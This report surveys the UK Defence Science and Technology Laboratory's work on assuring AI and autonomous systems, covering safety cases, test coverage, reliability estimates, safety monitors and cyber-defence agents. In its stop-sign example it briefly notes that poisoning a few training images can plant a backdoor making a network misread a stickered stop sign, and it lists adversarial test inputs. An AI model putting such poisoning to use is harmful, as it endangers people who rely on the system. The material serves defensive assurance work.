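# Dstl research on the assurance of AI and autonomous systems

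## Dstl, the idea of assurance and the first public guides, 2019–2020

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the science laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence. Its research includes assurance, which means evidence organised into an argument that shows how far a system or algorithm deserves trust. This report covers systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). Some are algorithms with a single job, such as picking out vehicles in a photograph. Others are autonomous systems, which build such algorithms into a vehicle, a robot or a program that chooses its own actions. Dstl began publishing guides to the field in 2019, five years before the ministry issued JSP 936, its main policy on dependable AI.

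### The laboratory and its place in the ministry

Dstl was created on 1 July 2001, when the government broke up the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency and privatised part of it. According to Dstl's annual report (2025), it was a trading fund, a public body funded by what it charges its customers, until April 2017, and has been an executive agency of the Ministry of Defence since. About 4,800 people, most of them scientists, engineers and analysts, work at its sites at Porton Down in Wiltshire and Portsdown Hill in Hampshire, according to *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*, Dstl's article for its 25th anniversary in 2026. The armed forces are its main customer, but it also does forensic work for the police after terrorist attacks. In 2018 it identified the nerve agent used in the Salisbury attack and took over the Home Office's own science centre.

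Dstl moved in the recent reorganisation of British defence but kept its name. In March 2025, shortly before that year's Strategic Defence Review, the Ministry of Defence set up the National Armaments Director Group to bring science, procurement, infrastructure and support under one head. Dstl now sits in the group's innovation arm beside UK Defence Innovation, according to the ministry's *National Armaments Director Group*. The ministry said the group was complete in April 2026, in *NAD Group fully established as Deputy NAD Andy Start retires*.

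One reason for a defence laboratory to work on assurance is that the ministry has to decide which AI systems to use and when. Dstl's *AI and data science*, a page from 2021, gives the laboratory's AI Lab the task of helping the ministry adopt AI responsibly and safely. It also quotes a government plan that expects the speed and efficacy of AI to decide some future conflicts. These two concerns conflict. Dstl's later guide to the subject, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), explains that without enough assurance, an organisation may field a system while it is still unsafe, or hold back a sound one and lose its benefits. Assurance helps the person deciding to judge which mistake is more likely.

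### What assurance consists of

Dstl bases assurance on test, evaluation, verification and validation, usually shortened to TEVV. Assurance does not guarantee that a system is safe, and it is not insurance, which pays out after something has gone wrong. An imaginary drone that flies its own route and looks for lorries will illustrate the differences between the four activities.

A test checks one specific function against a pass mark, such as whether a drone turns for home when its battery drops to 30 per cent. An evaluation combines many tests with experimental use and ends in an overall judgement, perhaps after a fortnight's flying with an army unit. Verification checks the drone against its specification, and validation checks it against what its users need. Suppose the contract asked for a drone that finds 95 lorries in every 100 in clear daylight. A drone that does this passes verification.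 If the unit needs to find lorries at dusk, under netting, the same drone fails validation, and further checks against the contract will not reveal the problem.

The evidence is of two kinds. Process evidence covers which engineering methods people used to build the system and whether records show that they followed them. Dstl regards a supplier's track record or professional accreditation as limited support. Product evidence concerns the finished item and comes largely from TEVV, with reports from service once the system is in use. It can be of high quality, but its scope is narrow because a trial covers only the conditions in which it was run. A good process can still produce a bad drone, and a drone that performs well over one training area in June may perform badly elsewhere in November. An assurance case, the document that sets out the claims, arguments and evidence for trusting a system,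 therefore generally draws on both kinds. An assurance case for a safety claim is usually called a safety case.

Besides test reports, an assurance case needs a claim that the reports are meant to support, such as that the drone will stay out of a village's airspace, and an explanation of why these particular results support it. Dstl also wants the case to include negative evidence, which engineers get by trying to make the system misbehave. It warns that a team that finds none has probably not looked hard enough. This advice is sensible because the case is often written by a supplier that wants to sell the system. Negative evidence also makes the case more useful by showing where the claim doesn't hold. If trials show that low sun blinds the drone's camera, the case should include that finding and limit the claim to the hours when it holds.

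### How much assurance a system needs

More assurance requires more evidence, and evidence costs money, so the amount should depend on what is at stake. Risk in the ordinary engineering sense combines the likelihood of a failure with its consequences, and engineers often state the likelihood as a rate, such as failures per flying hour. Dstl adds exposure to this: how many systems are in use, and for how long. It makes the point with two charts. A multiplication makes it too:

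expected harm = failures per hour × harm per failure × number of systems × hours per system

Say that the lorry-finding drone suffers one dangerous failure in every 100,000 flying hours. These figures are invented for the illustration.

| | Short trial | Full fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 5 | 2,000 |
| Hours flown by each | 20 | 5,000 |
| Total flying hours | 100 | 10,000,000 |
| Expected dangerous failures | 0.001 | 100 |

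Both columns describe the same drone. A dangerous failure is a one-in-a-thousand event in the trial, but commanders should plan for about a hundred such failures across the fleet. The risk is multiplied again by the harm each failure could do, since a drone that falls on a market may kill people, whereas on an empty range only the drone is lost. Dstl gives the transatlantic airliner as an example of a system at the demanding end of the scale. At the other end it places a handful of systems that run briefly, or systems that seldom fail and do little harm when they do.

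Testing alone is also not a practical way to demonstrate very low failure rates. If failures strike at random at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*rT*). To rule out a rate of *r* or worse with 95 per cent confidence, a failure-free trial must last long enough for that chance to fall to 0.05, which is about 3/*r* hours. For one failure in 100,000 hours, that means 300,000 flying hours without a dangerous failure. Suppose the ministry will accept only one such failure in the fleet's entire life of ten million flying hours. The trial would then have to last 30 million hours, three times the fleet's life. The safety argument must therefore also rest on process evidence, a design that contains failures, or reduced exposure. Flying fewer drones for fewer hours lowers the expected harm even if the drones themselves are unchanged, and Dstl names reducing exposure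 as a remedy in its own right.

### Behaviour learned from data

All of this applies to an ordinary aircraft as much as to an AI system, but many AI systems differ in where their behaviour comes from. *The Dstl Biscuit Book*, by Torres Torres, Hart and Emery, explains this with two robot mice in a maze. One mouse follows a programmer's rules for finding the reward. It does well until it meets an obstacle the programmer didn't think of, and then it gets stuck. The other mouse uses machine learning. Over many runs, it gradually works out its own rules by trial and error, though nothing in its robot brain looks like a rule a person would write. Learning to recognise objects in pictures works in a similar way. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. People label a large set of images, some with lorries and some without, and feed them to the network.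 Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels, without anyone writing down what a lorry looks like.

Developers then show the network two further sets of images. They use one to tune the network and to catch over-fitting, where it has learned incidental features of its training examples. For example, a network meant to find tanks may have learned to find green things. They keep the other set for a final test, and no image may appear in more than one set. Machine-learning practitioners call the tuning stage "validation", which is confusing because in assurance the word means checking that a system meets its users' needs. A model can pass the tuning stage and still not meet those needs.

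An engineer can read the programmed mouse's rules and predict which obstacles will stop it. The learning mouse has no such rules to read, and its appeal is that it may get past an obstacle nobody foresaw. But a test needs an expected answer, and nobody has written one for a situation that nobody foresaw. Dstl identifies the ability to respond to the unexpected as both what makes autonomous systems valuable and what makes them hard to assure, and suggests that such systems may need continuing checks while they are in use. The parable somewhat obscures a point that Torres Torres and colleagues stress elsewhere in their book, that a model cannot learn what its examples do not contain. The learning mouse may therefore get past a new obstacle or fail at it in some new way, and engineers cannot predict which from its record on old obstacles.

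### The 2019 guide and its 2025 revision

*The Dstl Biscuit Book* was the first in a series of what Dstl calls "biscuit books", short, non-technical guides that a reader can dip into over tea. Mercedes Torres Torres of the University of Nottingham wrote it with Glen Hart and Toni Emery of Dstl. According to the accompanying web page, Dstl's *AI, data science and machine learning* (2019), the laboratory's AI Lab published the guide on 23 July 2019 for the people it works with inside and outside the ministry.

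The book defines AI as the theories and techniques that let computers perform tasks which normally need human or biological intelligence. This definition covers both mice. The book acknowledges that no definition is universally accepted, and cites a study of more than 2,800 European start-ups that claimed to use AI, of which only 40 per cent did. Most of the rest covers machine learning, including its weaknesses. In one example, a company built a program in 2014 to filter job applications and trained it on ten years of its own biased hiring. The program marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Test data from the same ten years would have had the same bias, so a good score on it would not have revealed the problem.

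The book has no section on assurance, but it teaches the standard measures of a classifier's performance, using a program that tries to pick out the men in a group. The program finds seven men, wrongly includes five women and misses four men. Its precision, the share of its selections that are right, is 7/12, or 0.583; its recall, the share of the men that it finds, is 7/11, or 0.636. Torres Torres and colleagues advise against buying the program. They do not explain what score would be good enough, or how that should depend on the job. They come closest when they discuss what they call the big problem with machine learning, that "nobody knows what it's doing". They write that this hardly matters for a program that looks for pictures of kittens, but that it does for one that controls an aircraft, because engineers cannot repair what they do not understand.

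Dstl revised the guide in 2025. The change log, Dstl's *AI, Data Science and Machine Learning* (2025), has nine entries for that year, all reading "New section added." These almost certainly record the conversion of the old document into web pages, because the web edition has nine sections and its contents page, Dstl's *AI, data science and machine learning*, follows the plan of the 2019 book. Dstl's *Limitations* repeats the kittens and aircraft examples nearly word for word. Dstl's *Machine learning* still lists text generation among problems that researchers are starting to explore, and Dstl's *Artificial intelligence* still gives Amazon's Alexa as its example of what existing AI can do. By 2025 the public had been using general-purpose language models for more than two years, but the contents page lists no section on them, and none on assurance. The advice is therefore older than the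 revision date suggests.

### The 2020 guide

The AI Lab's next guide, Dstl's *Building Blocks for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), moved from the algorithm to the system around it. It starts from the observation that an impressive demonstration seldom turns quickly into something useful, because people focus on the technology and overlook everything else. Dstl published the guide for its customers on 23 October 2020, as announced on the release page, Dstl's *Building Blocks for AI and Autonomy* (2020). It offers advice from research teams and, according to a note at the front, does not represent government policy.

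It keeps the 2019 definition of AI and adds two more. Autonomy is the characteristic of a system that uses AI to determine its own course of action by making its own decisions. An autonomous system is one whose AI-based components allow it to do this. A self-driving car qualifies, and so does an email filter that decides which messages to block. Taken literally, the definition also covers the programmed mouse, since the 2019 book counts hand-written rules like the mouse's as AI and the mouse picks its own way through the maze. But the mouse fails as soon as it meets something unexpected. In 2021 Dstl kept the definitions but added the distinction that matters for assurance. It separated autonomous systems from "highly-automated" ones by their ability to respond to situations that nobody had programmed or anticipated.

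The nine building blocks fall into three groups. Data, algorithms, platform and integration make up the AI itself. Advantage, consent and confidence determine whether a project succeeds. They cover whether it brings a benefit, whether law, ethics and policy allow it, and whether people have grounds to trust it. Enterprise and expertise cover the organisation and its staff. Under each heading, Dstl lists questions for a project team to ask early, so that it does not overlook a problem that later causes an expensive failure, such as the loss of an aircraft.

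The confidence block includes four questions about assurance. Can the team certify that the system meets the relevant regulations? Will its functions work reliably for as long as they need to, even if the system goes on learning and its performance shifts? What must the system never do, and how can the team prevent it? What level of assurance does the system require? The same block also covers who needs to trust the system, whether anyone must be able to explain its decisions, and whether it will fail gracefully outside the conditions it was designed for. Other blocks contain questions that bear on assurance too. Under data, for instance, a team should ask whether examples from one period will still represent what the system encounters years later.

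A team that could answer all of these questions would have much of an assurance case. But the guide does not define assurance, and it deliberately leaves out how to do the tasks its questions cover. It includes a question about the required level of assurance, for example, but provides no scale for measuring that level and no explanation of what evidence to collect or how to combine it. Dstl took up those matters in its 2021 guide.

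## Research on evidence for machine learning, from 2019

While the AI Lab was writing for non-specialists, other Dstl staff worked with universities and contractors on what evidence to collect about a machine-learning component and how to combine it. They started with a problem of traceability, the ability to follow each requirement to the part of the system that meets it, and back.

Rob Ashmore, a Dstl Fellow, illustrated the problem in the University of York's *The importance of intent* (2019) with a rule from aviation. Thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, should work only when it is on the ground. Engineers cannot code "on the ground" directly, so they might fit each main undercarriage leg with a switch that closes under weight, and require a signal from both. Because a switch may break, they also accept one switch plus a spinning wheel. They then have to allow for crosswinds,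 which can put all the weight on one leg, and wet runways, where the wheel may slide instead of spinning. In traditional software, each refinement becomes a written requirement traceable to the code. In machine learning, examples in the training data replace those requirements, and the refinements may never be written down. Ashmore advised listing the awkward cases anyway, then asking how the training data represent each one and how the tests check it. Some answers are hard to get, because collecting data on a system failure can be difficult or even unethical.

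### A survey of the machine-learning lifecycle

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) examined assurance across the whole life of a machine learning model. Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson work at the University of York, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published the final version in 2021. The paper divided the work into four stages, in which developers collect and prepare data, train a model, check it on inputs not used in training, and build it into a system that they monitor and update. A model that fails its checks goes back to an earlier stage. Across the four stages, the paper named 14 properties that an assurance case should demonstrate, reviewed the methods for demonstrating them, and listed 35 open challenges.

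| Stage | Desired properties | Open challenges | Example of a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data management | Relevant, complete, balanced, accurate | 11 | Showing that simulated data suit the real conditions of use |
| Model learning | Performant, robust, reusable, interpretable | 10 | Explaining the overall behaviour of a complex model |
| Model verification | Comprehensive, contextually relevant, comprehensible | 8 | Finding a measure of test coverage with proven value |
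| Model deployment | Fit for purpose, tolerated, adaptable | 6 | Noticing in time that the inputs have changed |

The four data properties, which the Ministry of Defence later used in JSP 936, have these meanings:

- Relevant data match the conditions in which the system will work. A set of German road signs is not relevant to a car for British roads.
- Complete data cover the range of those conditions and their combinations. If each kind of animal in a set of photographs appears against its own kind of background, the set is incomplete, and a network may learn the backgrounds.
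- Balanced data contain enough examples of each class and feature. A set made up almost entirely of volunteers aged 20 to 40 is unbalanced if the system has to work for people of all ages.
- Accurate data have correct measurements and labels. When somebody walks along astride a bicycle, one person may write "pedestrian" and another "cyclist".

A team can find an imbalance in a dataset by counting, but completeness is much harder to judge because the team has to know what could happen. Ashmore and colleagues divide inputs into those that arise in normal operation, those that follow a fault elsewhere in the system, and those that an attacker creates. For instance, a fly on the camera lens is part of normal operation, while a cracked lens is a fault. They found no settled way to measure how well a dataset covers normal operation or attack, and no verifiable way to generate examples of faults.

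In the model-learning stage, a model is performant if it does well on measures suited to its task, and robust if it also works well on inputs unlike its training examples. A reusable model can be used in another system, which saves training time but can transfer hidden faults. An interpretable model provides information that helps people analyse its decisions. Several methods could explain a single decision, but none could usefully explain a complex model's full range of behaviour.

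Verification should be comprehensive, covering all the requirements and operating conditions. Programmers often measure this by how much of the code their tests have run. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, because the same code runs for every input and the behaviour depends on the weights. Researchers had proposed measuring how many artificial neurons or regions of data a test reaches, but nobody had shown how much assurance a given score provided, so nobody could set a pass mark.

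Verification should also be contextually relevant. The most rigorous methods can prove that a network's answer will stay the same within a small region around one image, but that region is a range of pixel values, from which an engineer can learn little about how much fog the system can stand. DeepTest, a method for driving systems, adds realistic fog or lens distortion to an image and checks that the answer does not change, so the new image does not need a label. It proves nothing about images it has not generated. Finally, results should be comprehensible, so that developers know what to fix. For example, if developers learn that the model misses white cars driving away on forest roads, they know which pictures to collect.

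Once a model is in service, the system around it has to detect wrong outputs and replace them with safe ones. One option is to run several models and compare their answers, but models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, and nobody knew how independent the models could be. There were even fewer methods for updating a model than for handling its mistakes.

An assurance team can use the survey as a checklist and a guide to methods, but not to decide how much evidence is enough. The survey includes no experiments of its own. According to the survey, none of the successful applications of machine learning it refers to was safety-critical, so there was little service experience to learn from. Its list of gaps describes the field in 2019.

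### Adelard's argument templates

A team could collect evidence of all 14 properties and still lack an argument that the system is safe. Dstl commissioned the London consultancy Adelard to show what such an argument might look like. The resulting paper, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), presents a safety case as a diagram of claims, arguments and evidence, with the claim that the system is acceptably safe at the top.

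"Acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so the templates replace it with the claim that the system meets all its safety requirements. This step is sound only if the requirements cover everything that safety depends on, which is a separate claim that needs its own support. The templates then split the main claim into two, that the system meets the requirements when it enters service and that it continues to meet them as it and its surroundings change. These claims are divided further until a document or test can support each one directly. Someone must also argue that the evidence is trustworthy, and that argument needs its own evidence, so the team has to decide where to stop.

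Adelard wrote templates for five parts of a case, covering requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor that uses machine learning, and later changes to the system. The safety monitor is a simpler component that watches a complex one and takes over when something looks wrong. It can check the surroundings, the sensor's internal state and its outputs. Bloomfield and colleagues thought such protection necessary because the sensors alone were too weak. They suggested one could plausibly claim that a system using the technology of the time would find 95 per cent of the traffic lights in one city, with 60 per cent confidence in that figure, or track 80 per cent of pedestrians who were visible for at least a second. However, a monitor may miss a wrong output that falls within the range it treats as safe.

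The templates also include defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Adelard collected them at two workshops in 2020 with staff from the ministry and Dstl and outside experts, and worked through an example that begins with the claim that a system's requirements are well defined. Reviewers raise three doubts about it:

- Engineers can trace a requirement to training data and test cases, but not to the part of the network that meets it. They can show that particular cases work, but not that every case will. The team responds with more tests and a narrower statement of what the system can detect.
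- A learned component may perform better or worse than the requirement allotted to it. The team adds a monitor or changes the requirement.
- Some requirements are too vague to yield a test. The team rewrites them, and the attempt to write tests helps to show which ones need it.

Each of these responses reduces the doubt without removing it completely. Sometimes the response changes what the system is claimed to do, and Adelard warns that risk owners and users must then be told about the new limits. The exercise is valuable because it exposes weaknesses while there is still time to act on them, but the case will omit any doubt that the reviewers do not think of.

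The templates cannot supply missing evidence. Adelard also could not say how to calculate the confidence that remains after a team has answered the defeaters, and called this a research topic. At the time of the report, it had not yet applied the templates to a specific vehicle. It had designed them around a transport vehicle on reasonably well-managed ground and a surveillance drone, both with passive defences only, and had excluded the ethical and legal questions of autonomous weapons. It chose these cases partly because safety and the mission seldom conflict in them. The templates give less help in the many areas of defence where the two do conflict.

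### Estimating how often a classifier will be wrong

A safety case for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, needs an estimate of how often the model will be wrong in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to produce this estimate. The researchers came from three universities and Dstl, which funded the work through a project on autonomous underwater vehicles. They drew on Adelard's templates for the upper part of the argument and concentrated on the probability at its base, that the classifier gets the next random input wrong.

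That probability depends on the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input is expected to occur in use. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same correct label. The distance between known examples with different labels sets the maximum size.
2. Estimate the operational profile. A statistical technique turns each recorded example into a small smooth hump and adds the humps together. The height of the result over a cell gives the cell's frequency.
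3. Estimate the chance of error in each cell by drawing random inputs from it and counting the classifier's mistakes. Known examples in the cell provide the correct label. If there are none, the label is whatever the classifier itself most often answers. A cell with conflicting labels counts as always wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's chance of error by its frequency, and add up the results:

probability of error = sum over all cells of (frequency of the cell × chance of error in the cell)

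The last step also combines the uncertainties of the separate estimates into an upper bound for the total. The example of the lorry-finding drone can illustrate the sum, using invented figures and three broad conditions instead of many tiny cells.

| Condition | Frequency | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Overcast | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
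| Dusk, under netting | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0132 |

The drone is wrong about 13 times in 1,000, and three-quarters of its errors occur at dusk, the rarest condition. Halving the errors at dusk would reduce the total by 38 per cent, while eliminating every daylight error would reduce it by only 5 per cent.

The same calculation shows the effect of a wrong profile. If the unit flies at dusk more often than planned, so that the frequencies are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the probability of error rises to 0.0331, two and a half times the first estimate, although the classifier is unchanged. If the developers had taken their frequencies from a balanced training set, with a third of the images from each condition, they would have predicted 0.0703. A profile based on past exercises also does not allow for an enemy who adapts. Drivers who learned of the weakness might move their lorries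 only at dusk and under netting, which would raise the error rate to 0.2.

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, points in a square that belong to one of two classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated the probability of error at 0.0049. The classifier's error rate on its test points was 0.0180, more than three times as high. If the test points followed the operational profile, that rate is a direct estimate of the same probability. They took the gap as a sign that the model was robust. Another possible cause is the rule for empty cells. If the classifier is consistently wrong in an empty cell, the rule takes its answer as the correct label, so the error is not counted.

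The upper bound is also inconsistent with the published variance. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, and the variance of 0.000004 implies a standard deviation of 0.002, so the bound should be about 0.0088. The published bound is 0.004899, which matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the variance. Two other artificial datasets show the same pattern. Either the variance column contains standard deviations, or the bounds are far too low.

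The team modifies the method for images because there are too many possible cells to examine. A second network compresses each image to a few numbers, and the team uses these to estimate the profile, then tests a sample of cells. Dong and colleagues tried this on two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network.

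| Images and training | Error on test images | Estimated probability of error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 0.0235 | 0.0005 |
| Digits, adversarial | 0.0212 | 0.0002 |
| Photographs, ordinary | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| Photographs, adversarial | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

For the photographs, which model is better depends on the measure. Adversarial training nearly doubled the errors on test images but cut the estimated probability of error by more than two-thirds. A buyer should trust the second result only if real images vary as the method assumes, with every small change to the pixels equally likely, and changes in light or weather do not follow that pattern. Adelard's team had already concluded that tests of stability around single points added little confidence, and that such small disturbances posed very little practical risk to autonomous vehicles. Dong and colleagues partly answer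 this objection by measuring what proportion of the disturbances cause errors and how often each cell arises, but they do not resolve the doubt about whether the disturbances are realistic.

The underwater vehicle was only simulated in these tests. It had to recognise six objects in a tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage, and the method again favoured adversarial training. On a physical ground vehicle that looked for five kinds of traffic sign, adversarial training lowered average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. The researchers concluded that such training can harm reliability when it reduces ordinary accuracy too much. The best check on the method used a medical model with only 11 inputs, for which the method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples. This supports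 the arithmetic for a small problem, but is weaker evidence for images with nearly 200,000 values each.

The estimates depend on seven assumptions. Three concern labels: the data reveal a minimum distance between classes, every input in a small enough cell has the same label, and the classifier beats random guessing in every cell. Two concern frequency: the data follow the operational profile, and inputs spread evenly within a cell. The other two are that the estimates for different cells are independent and that, for images, the choice of cells to sample is the main source of uncertainty. The authors concede that developers often collect balanced data that do not follow the profile, and that independence is hard to justify. They suggest reweighting the data and updating the profile during service.

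Even a sound estimate would not determine what rate is acceptable. Dong and colleagues trace how a misclassified object could lead the vehicle too close to an underwater structure. They suggest using the record of human divers and remote operators as the standard to match, but warn that a lack of data on that record could make this difficult. The method can therefore help to compare classifiers and identify where their errors matter most, but it does not establish that a vehicle is safe enough.

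### Testing agents that defend networks

The reliability method assumes that each input has one correct label and that inputs arrive independently. Neither assumption holds for a program that defends a computer network, because each action changes the network and the attacker responds. Dstl has studied such programs, called agents, in its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme. According to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, the consultancy Frazer-Nash delivers the agents and the defence contractor QinetiQ is responsible for evaluating them.

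QinetiQ also developed a test and evaluation blueprint for Dstl. The company's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025) describes a six-phase process that repeats cycles of evaluation and refinement, gathers evidence to reduce uncertainty, and keeps a running estimate of the main risks. QinetiQ says it has demonstrated the process on agents trained by a third party. This is a contractor's account of its own product, so it is better evidence of the blueprint's purpose than of how well it works.

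*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper whose authors include Dstl and QinetiQ staff, gives more detail about what the programme needs to test. It lists six priorities for an agent and describes them all as open problems: handling the huge number of possible situations and actions, serving the mission as a whole, coping with unfamiliar networks and attackers, avoiding creating new weaknesses, recording its reasons, and running on the computing power available. In a project on military convoys, for example, agents are trained to serve the mission by earning points for vehicles that arrive on time with their cargo.

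Early results are mixed. In a simple simulated attack, a learning agent beat a set of rules written with the help of an experienced human defender in about half of the cases. It also adapted to an accidental error in the network's configuration that the rules missed. In a simulation of a ship's control systems, teams of agents won more than 95 per cent of the time while seeing only three-quarters of the alerts. They faced two types of attack, so the figure does not measure how well they would do against other types.

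The simulators also limit the evidence. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes two simulators used in British defence research. YAWNING-TITAN reduces a network to an abstract graph, while PrimAITE adds the activity of ordinary users and more realistic attacks. Success in either simulator supports a claim about a real network only if the simulator reproduces the features that matter in that network. Ashmore and colleagues had listed this among the gaps in 2019. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), funded by Dstl and the National Cyber Security Centre, also used abstract simulations. It argues that the duty to test agents before deployment grows as simulators come closer to operational networks. Miles and colleagues report one trial on physical equipment, with sensors, a robot, servers and laptops, in which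 the agent's responses to a real attack were comparable to a human defender's.

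## The 2021 guide to assurance and the questions it left open

The research described so far mostly concerned single components. In December 2021 Dstl published *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a biscuit book that also covers what surrounds them. It divides assurance into seven layers: requirements, computing hardware, data, the algorithm, its integration into a system, the system itself, and the "system-of-systems", which includes the other systems it interacts with. Law and ethics apply to all seven layers, and adversaries may attack at any of them.

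The guide mentions a stop sign once, in a warning against mistaking one for a 50 mph sign. A stop sign can also show how the layers depend on one another. Suppose the army wants a driverless lorry to carry supplies between two depots on British roads. This example and its figures are invented.

### One stop sign in seven layers

"Stop at every stop sign" is too vague a requirement to test. It doesn't specify whether the lorry must obey a sign half hidden by a hedge, or a picture of one on the back of a van. It also doesn't specify how far away the lorry must be able to recognise a sign. At 30 mph the lorry travels 13.4 metres a second, and if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs *v*²/2*a*, or 30 metres, to stop. The team might therefore require it to recognise a sign from 50 metres away.

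Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) take a similar step with a pedestrian crossing in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, which sets out the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. They start from the need to identify pedestrians from 50 metres and end with a rule that the box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. AMLAS came out ten months before the guide. The guide's reference list omits AMLAS but includes the 2019 survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson. Calinescu and Paterson also worked on AMLAS, so the two documents may share ideas from the survey.

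Hardware matters because the lorry has only 20 metres, or 1.5 seconds, between the point of recognition and the point where it must brake. A network that takes two seconds will give the right answer too late. The lorry's computer may also store numbers less precisely than the machines used to train the network, which can change the network's output. Dstl advises running most or all of the algorithm's tests on the operational hardware if possible, and testing again whenever the hardware, algorithm or data change.

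The training data need stop signs in the weather, light and positions that the lorry will meet, with labels that several people have checked. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2022), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network for safety engineers, suggests that a neural network that recognises British signs may become more robust if it also trains on foreign ones. An attacker who alters only a few training images can plant a backdoor that makes the neural network mistake a stop sign with a yellow sticker for a 50 mph sign.

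Integration connects the network to the cameras and brakes. If a camera fails, a substitute input may keep the lorry going just long enough to stop. At the system layer, the team has to define which roads the lorry will use and what counts as safe on them, since a lorry stopped on a level crossing is not safe. The team can't rely on a supervisor reacting faster than a human can. The system-of-systems includes the vehicle behind, whose software may not allow for a sudden stop. Legal and ethical questions include who is responsible for a collision, and whether bystanders bear risks from a delivery that doesn't benefit them.

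A gap in one layer can undermine good work in the others. Suppose the photographers worked only by day. The test images come from the same collection, so the network scores 99 per cent and nobody notices the gap. The integration engineers then design safeguards for a network that misses one sign in 100, and the system team approves night journeys on the same basis, though the network may miss far more signs after dark.

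### Principles for algorithms and kinds of input

Dstl bases the assurance of algorithms on three principles:

1. Understand what the system needs from the algorithm. It may be easier to concentrate on safety, and on what must never happen, than to describe everything the algorithm may do.
2. Relate those needs to the implementation. Much of the link runs through the training data, but the type of algorithm and the loss function matter too. The loss function is the formula that scores mistakes during training.
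3. Show that the implementation is appropriate. This calls for trustworthy software tools and, for the most critical algorithms, tests by an independent team on independent data.

The choice of loss function can change which answer a network gives. Suppose the network sees a dirty sign and assigns a 90 per cent probability to a 50 mph sign and 10 per cent to a stop sign. If both mistakes are equally bad, "50" is the better answer. If missing a stop sign is 100 times worse, "50" has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, while "stop" has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A loss function with those weights would push the network towards "stop", but it would also cause more needless stops.

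Testing for the third principle requires choosing which inputs to use. Dstl distinguishes four input domains. Three are the normal, faulty and hostile inputs from the 2019 survey, and the fourth is a wider domain.

| Domain | What it contains | A test for the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Anything the software can accept | Random pixels: does the software cope without crashing? |
| Operational | Inputs to expect in use | A sign in rain or at dusk: does the network find it? |
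| Failure | Operational inputs after a fault elsewhere | A frozen camera picture: does the lorry notice? |
| Adversarial | Operational inputs during an attack | A sign with stickers: does the network still read it? |

The failure and adversarial domains lie inside the operational domain, which lies inside the input domain. The input domain is too large to test fully. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, each with 256 levels, so the number of possible images has about 29,600 digits. Nearly all of these images are noise, and tests spread evenly among them would almost never include a road. Dividing the inputs into domains lets a team focus its effort where the risk lies. For example, a lorry that stays inside a guarded depot may need fewer adversarial tests than one on public roads.

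Within each domain, Dstl asks for coverage that is meaningful to a user, such as similar numbers of images from different environmental conditions. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) argues that high coverage alone doesn't make a test set good at finding faults, and recommends a mix of normal, boundary, corner and adversarial cases. SCSC also recommends deliberately negative tests. For the lorry, these could include red balloons and round signs, which it should not stop for.

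### What a conventional monitor can do

The lorry's safety need not rest on the network alone. Suppose a conventional program holds a map of the stop signs on the route and brakes if the lorry comes within 40 metres of one that the network has not reported. The army will accept one missed sign in 100,000. By the earlier rule that a failure-free trial must last about 3/*r*, the network alone would have to pass 300,000 signs without a miss. If the monitor fails at one sign in 1,000, and its failures are independent of the network's, the network may miss one in 100:

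1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

About 300 signs without a miss would support that claim. The monitor needs its own evidence, but engineers have established ways of checking conventional software. Hawkins and colleagues likewise allow a lighter burden on a learned component when non-learned components provide redundancy.

The saving depends on the two failing independently. A temporary sign at roadworks may be both missing from the map and unlike the signs in the training data, so both protections could fail together. The monitor also makes the lorry less useful. If poor positioning causes a false alarm at 2 per cent of junctions, the lorry has only a 45 per cent chance (0.98⁴⁰) of completing a route with 40 junctions without a needless stop. As Dstl points out, a system that spends most of its time in a "stationary safe state" is not much use, so some confidence in the AI itself is still necessary.

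### Vague requirements and unknown right answers

AI is attractive for problems that nobody can define precisely, so its requirements are often vague. Training data then replace many written requirements, as in the thrust reverser example, and SCSC notes that neither users nor developers can directly inspect a requirement expressed as data.

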